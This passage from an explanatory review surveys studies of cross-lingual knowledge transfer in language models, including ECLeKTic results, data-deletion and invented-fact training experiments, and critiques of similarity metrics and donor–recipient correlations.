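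| Model | Overall | Transfer, as published | Transfer, other 11 languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 | 35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8 | 23.5 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.6 | 17.2 | 10 |

The correction matters most for the weak models. OLMo 2 scores 9.3% on a second version of the test, which is built from more popular articles and leaves out the source language.

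In the Qwen 2.5 family, the overall score rose with almost every increase in size, but the transfer score levelled off at around 14 billion parameters. The larger models had learned more facts in the source language but transferred only a slightly larger share of them to other languages.

The facts that fail to transfer are often still in the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 34.5% overall with no help, 41.4% when the prompt named the source language, 47.4% when it also gave the article's title, and 94.3% when the prompt included the source-language passage. Diskind and colleagues also tested their prompts on ECLeKTic. Accuracy averaged 38.4% when the models simply answered in the language of the question, and reached 59.3% with the best method, which worked through several languages and combined the answers.

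Models are therefore much better at using a fact from a text in another language than at recalling one they learned in another language, though reading across languages has limits too. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a Wikipedia article in English and its counterpart in another language, then asked about events that happened after each model was trained. When only the non-English article contained the answer, the closed models mostly found it whichever language the question was in, but three small open models scored 12 to 18 points lower when asked in English. When the researchers edited the English article to contradict the other one, the models tended to follow the article in the language of the question.

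Script strongly affects whether a model can recall in one language a fact it learned in another. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer scores ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts asked in Japanese to 100% for German facts asked in Indonesian. Indonesian isn't related to German, but both use the Latin alphabet. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) found that a difference in script predicted failure better than the language or its family. Giving the models the key names in the source language's spelling helped most on questions that crossed scripts, so part of the problem is recognising names.

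ECLeKTic's main advantage is that it works on closed models. But the lack of an English Wikipedia article is weak evidence that a model never read the fact in English. An English fan site might mention Tobias Meister, and the benchmark would then count a correct English answer as transfer even if the model had learned the fact from that site.

### Removing the facts from the training text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, avoided this problem by controlling the model's training data. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixing in some English to preserve what it had already learned. Before the Persian training, they deleted text about 437 chosen people, places and things. After the training, they tested the model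 in Persian on 500 facts about them, such as where Albert Einstein died.

The model could get such a question right by carrying the fact over from English, learning it from the Persian text, or guessing from a shallow cue, such as a name that sounds French. Deleting text prevents the model from learning the fact in Persian. To limit guessing, the researchers gave each question four wrong answers that were hard to rule out. For a capital city, these might include the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours. The model's answer was the one that made the completed sentence most probable, averaged over five phrasings written by a native speaker.

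They tried several ways of deleting text. The table gives the percentage accuracy in Persian on all 500 facts, on those the same model got right in English (transfer accuracy), and on those it got wrong in English (non-transfer accuracy).

| Persian training text | All facts | Right in English | Wrong in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the English starting model) | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
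| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Without randomly chosen sentences | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| With those sentences replaced by neutral ones | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |

When only the sentences that link Einstein to Princeton were deleted, the model still got right in Persian 30.1% of the facts it had got wrong in English, probably because it pieced some of them together from neighbouring sentences. Deleting every sentence that mentions Einstein brought this down to 24.4%. That removed 8.5% of the Persian text, but deleting a similar amount at random, while keeping everything about the chosen subjects, did no harm, so the drop comes from the missing facts.

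Random guessing among five answers should give 20%, but the English starting model got 26.0% in Persian, which it had never been trained on. Oji and colleagues treat this figure as the empirical floor, the score to expect without any relevant knowledge. With 500 questions, a six-point gap is too large to be luck. It may arise because the right answers are often better-known names, which a model may find likelier regardless of the question.

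The transfer accuracy of 39.9% is well above this floor, and the non-transfer accuracy of 24.4% is just below it. The 15.5-point gap looks like transfer, but some facts might just be easier to get right in both languages. If that alone explained the gap, the English starting model should have a similar one, but its two figures differ by only 3.4 points.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the starting model can hardly read Persian, and a French-sounding name makes a question easier only for a model that can recognise the name in Persian script. Shallow cues evidently helped the models that could read Persian, since transfer accuracy rose from 39.9% to 49.9% when the researchers replaced the hard wrong answers with random ones. A better control would be a model trained only on the Persian text with the subjects deleted, because it could use the cues but would have no English facts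 to carry over.

Even taken at face value, the gap implies little transfer. Suppose the model carries over a share t of the facts it got right in English and otherwise scores 24.4%. Then

0.399 = t + (1 − t) × 0.244,

which gives t ≈ 0.2, or about one fact in five. The true share is probably a little higher, because some of the right answers in English were lucky guesses with nothing behind them to transfer.

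The facts that transferred were mostly about famous subjects. Scores stayed near the floor for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, and reached 46% to 51% for those that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times. The model scored only 25.0% on facts about Iranian and other Persian-related subjects, but it had almost nothing to transfer, since it got just 21.1% of them right in English. These subjects appeared a median of 284 times in the English text, compared with 196,000 for the other subjects.

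The study covers one small model and one pair of languages with different scripts. A larger model, or a pair such as English and Spanish, might do better.

### Invented facts

Facts that nobody has ever written about give still tighter control. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, made up 2,048 of them, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. They trained models from scratch on two languages and slipped short texts about each fact into the training data 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. For languages A and B, they fitted

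accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B),

and reported β_B / β_A, the value of reading the fact in the other language as a percentage of reading it in the language of the test.

In one run with English and Arabic, 1,000 English exposures raised English accuracy by about 49 points, while 1,000 Arabic exposures raised it by 0.3. Averaged over both directions, the transfer score was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. For English and Russian, it was 1.9%. These figures assume that accuracy rises in a straight line with exposures, which is only approximate because each further exposure adds less than the one before, but no reasonable curve would make the transfer substantial.

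To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. Transfer between them was indistinguishable from zero (−2.6%). Differences in grammar, culture or the amount of text can't explain that result. They then replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent from a dictionary, keeping the Arabic word order, so that both languages used the same tokens. Transfer rose to 12.6%. When they shuffled the dictionary so that the words no longer matched in meaning, it fell to 3.0%.

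This result shows less transfer than the Persian one, but the two are compatible. Arqous appeared at most about 1,000 times per language in training, and subjects that rare in English didn't transfer in the Persian study either.

### Does similarity predict transfer?

Gaber and colleagues' experiments are evidence against using similarity scores to measure transfer. In the model trained on two copies of English, the copies' token vectors had a similar structure, and a linear map could largely align them, yet no facts transferred between them. CKA would probably be high for the copies, as it was for the separately trained Goldfish models. Gaber and colleagues also trained an English–Arabic model to give translations similar averaged activations, but transfer reached only 2.5%. Other studies that increased alignment through training found modest and uneven gains, mostly on skills.

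A controlled study by Google DeepMind suggests the opposite. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models of about 2 million parameters on facts about where and when people were born and died, written in two artificial languages. The names, cities and years were the same in both languages, and only the surrounding sentences differed. All the models learned the facts almost perfectly in the language they were written in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from about 40% to 100%.

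Blum and colleagues took each model's hidden states just before it had to name the city or year. They measured how similar the states were for the same fact in the two languages, and divided that by the similarity within one language. Across training runs, this ratio correlated at 0.97 with recall in the other language. Using the ratio to pick the best runs worked about as well as using a small test set.

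This evidence is better than most language-level correlations, because every model was equally good within each language, so general ability can't explain the differences. It still has a common cause, since the share of facts stated in both languages in the training data also correlated strongly with recall. It is also weak evidence about the usual scores, which average the hidden states of ordinary sentences. A model could place two translations of a news sentence close together while storing facts about Arqous separately in each language.

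The two studies probably got different results because they wrote names differently. In Blum and colleagues' data, "Alice Brown" is the same token in both languages, so the name already links the two versions of each fact. Gaber and colleagues spelled invented names in each language's own script. Without a shared token, similar hidden states elsewhere in the sentence don't seem to provide that link.

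### Teaching a skill in one language

In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) studied how skills transfer between languages in nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on one benchmark in one language, using 215 to 300 examples, and tested it on the same benchmark in ten other languages. The four benchmarks covered science questions, everyday inference, common falsehoods and exam knowledge. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small number of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

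Accuracy in the other languages rose by an average of 1.25 percentage points, about 62% of the gain in the language used for fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on a different benchmark in a different language also raised accuracy by 0.78 points. More than half of the 1.25 points may therefore come from something general, such as practice with multiple-choice questions, rather than from the specific skill.

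The test language accounted for 75% of the variation in gains, and the fine-tuning language for 9%. Spanish and Italian gained most from fine-tuning in other languages, and Hindi and Bengali gained least. However, fine-tuning in Hindi or Bengali helped other languages somewhat more. Gains were smaller when the two languages differed more in syntax. The language groupings held across models, but the exact ranking of languages did not.

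A model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any training. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six small models four worked examples in one language and a question in the same language or another, for seven tasks and up to 18 languages. Examples in the question's language worked best in only about 24% of cases, and English examples worked worst in about 16%. By chance, the question's language would be best in 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the number of languages in the task, so matching the languages helps a little.

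Their most striking result is that languages which do well as the language of the question seem to do badly as the language of the examples, with a correlation of −0.932. They suggest that English examples may trigger too many habits from training, and that examples in rarer languages force a model to attend to the task. But the correlation may be an artefact of the scoring. For each language L, they averaged performance over the *other* languages. Suppose the language of the examples makes no difference at all, and a question in language L always scores r_L. Then

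recipient score of L = r_L,
donor score of L = (sum of all r − r_L) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of languages. English has the highest r, so leaving it out lowers its own donor score. The donor score falls in a straight line as the recipient score rises, and the correlation is exactly −1. A figure of −0.932 is therefore close to what we'd expect if the language of the examples hardly mattered. The reported advantage of examples in low-resource languages may have the same cause. Subtracting each target language's average before comparing sources would settle it.

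The same problem affects their comparison of CKA and linguistic similarity as predictors of performance. They computed CKA between languages from averaged last-layer states on FLORES, and it tracked performance much better than linguistic similarity did, though unevenly across tasks and models. They conclude that prompts rely on the structure a model learned in training rather than on how alike two languages are. But if most of the variation comes from the target language, a well-covered target could have both high CKA and high accuracy with any examples. Linguistic similarity doesn't follow the target in that way, so it would look unhelpful even if it helped a little. CKA also showed no strong link with whether the models replied in the wrong language. NeuronXA's correlation of about 0.85 with its two transfer tests is open to the same objection, because it also compares across languages.

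### Why direction matters

Transfer between two languages is often stronger in one direction than the other. In ECLeKTic, Gemini 2.0 Pro averaged 78.6% when transferring facts from Hindi to other languages and 59.6% when transferring them to Hindi. Cosine similarity and CKA scores are the same whichever language comes first, so they can't predict such a difference.

The difference could have explanations other than information flowing more easily out of Hindi. If a model reads Hindi less well, the facts it gets right in Hindi may be the best-known ones, which texts in other languages are also more likely to mention. Answering in Hindi also requires the model to recognise and write names in Devanagari.

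Some models also answer factual questions better in another language than in English. *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025) asked models questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests, both in the original language and in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 78.1% of the Korean questions right in Korean and 67.6% in English. Both Gemini and GPT-4o-mini did better in the original language on all three sets, but Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small did better in English on the Arabic set. The English versions came from Google Translate, so translation errors may account for some of the lower scores in English. Telling the models to think in the original language while answering the English questions usually helped, by up to about three points.

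### Facts and skills

*Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) found that recent models had made great progress at transfer on maths and on a hard exam benchmark, but progress on ECLeKTic had stalled. Generating reasoning before answering helped on all three, perhaps because the model can translate the question into English first. Gemini models wrote about 5% more reasoning for maths questions in other languages than for English ones, and 15% to 20% more in most other settings.

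One explanation is that a skill applies to many cases, while each fact has to be learned separately. Long division follows the same steps whatever the numbers, and a model sees millions of examples of reasoning in many languages. Kang and Kim argue that factual recall depends instead on whether the training text contained that particular fact. A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but to say who dubs Brad Pitt, it has to retrieve a stored name, and the tokens in the question may look nothing like those it learned the name from.

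Reasoning in English works well for arithmetic, because the translated question contains everything the model needs. If the model learned a fact in Hindi, translating the question into English may make the fact harder to recall. Search tools reduce this problem in practice, since a model that can find the right page doesn't need to recall the fact.

Skills don't always transfer between languages, though. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested recent models on algorithmic puzzles in several languages and found performance gaps that varied by puzzle and model. The gaps appeared only at intermediate difficulty, as we'd expect if models solve the easy puzzles in every language and the hardest in none. A benchmark that is too easy or too hard would therefore miss them. Longer thinking wasn't clearly associated with smaller gaps.
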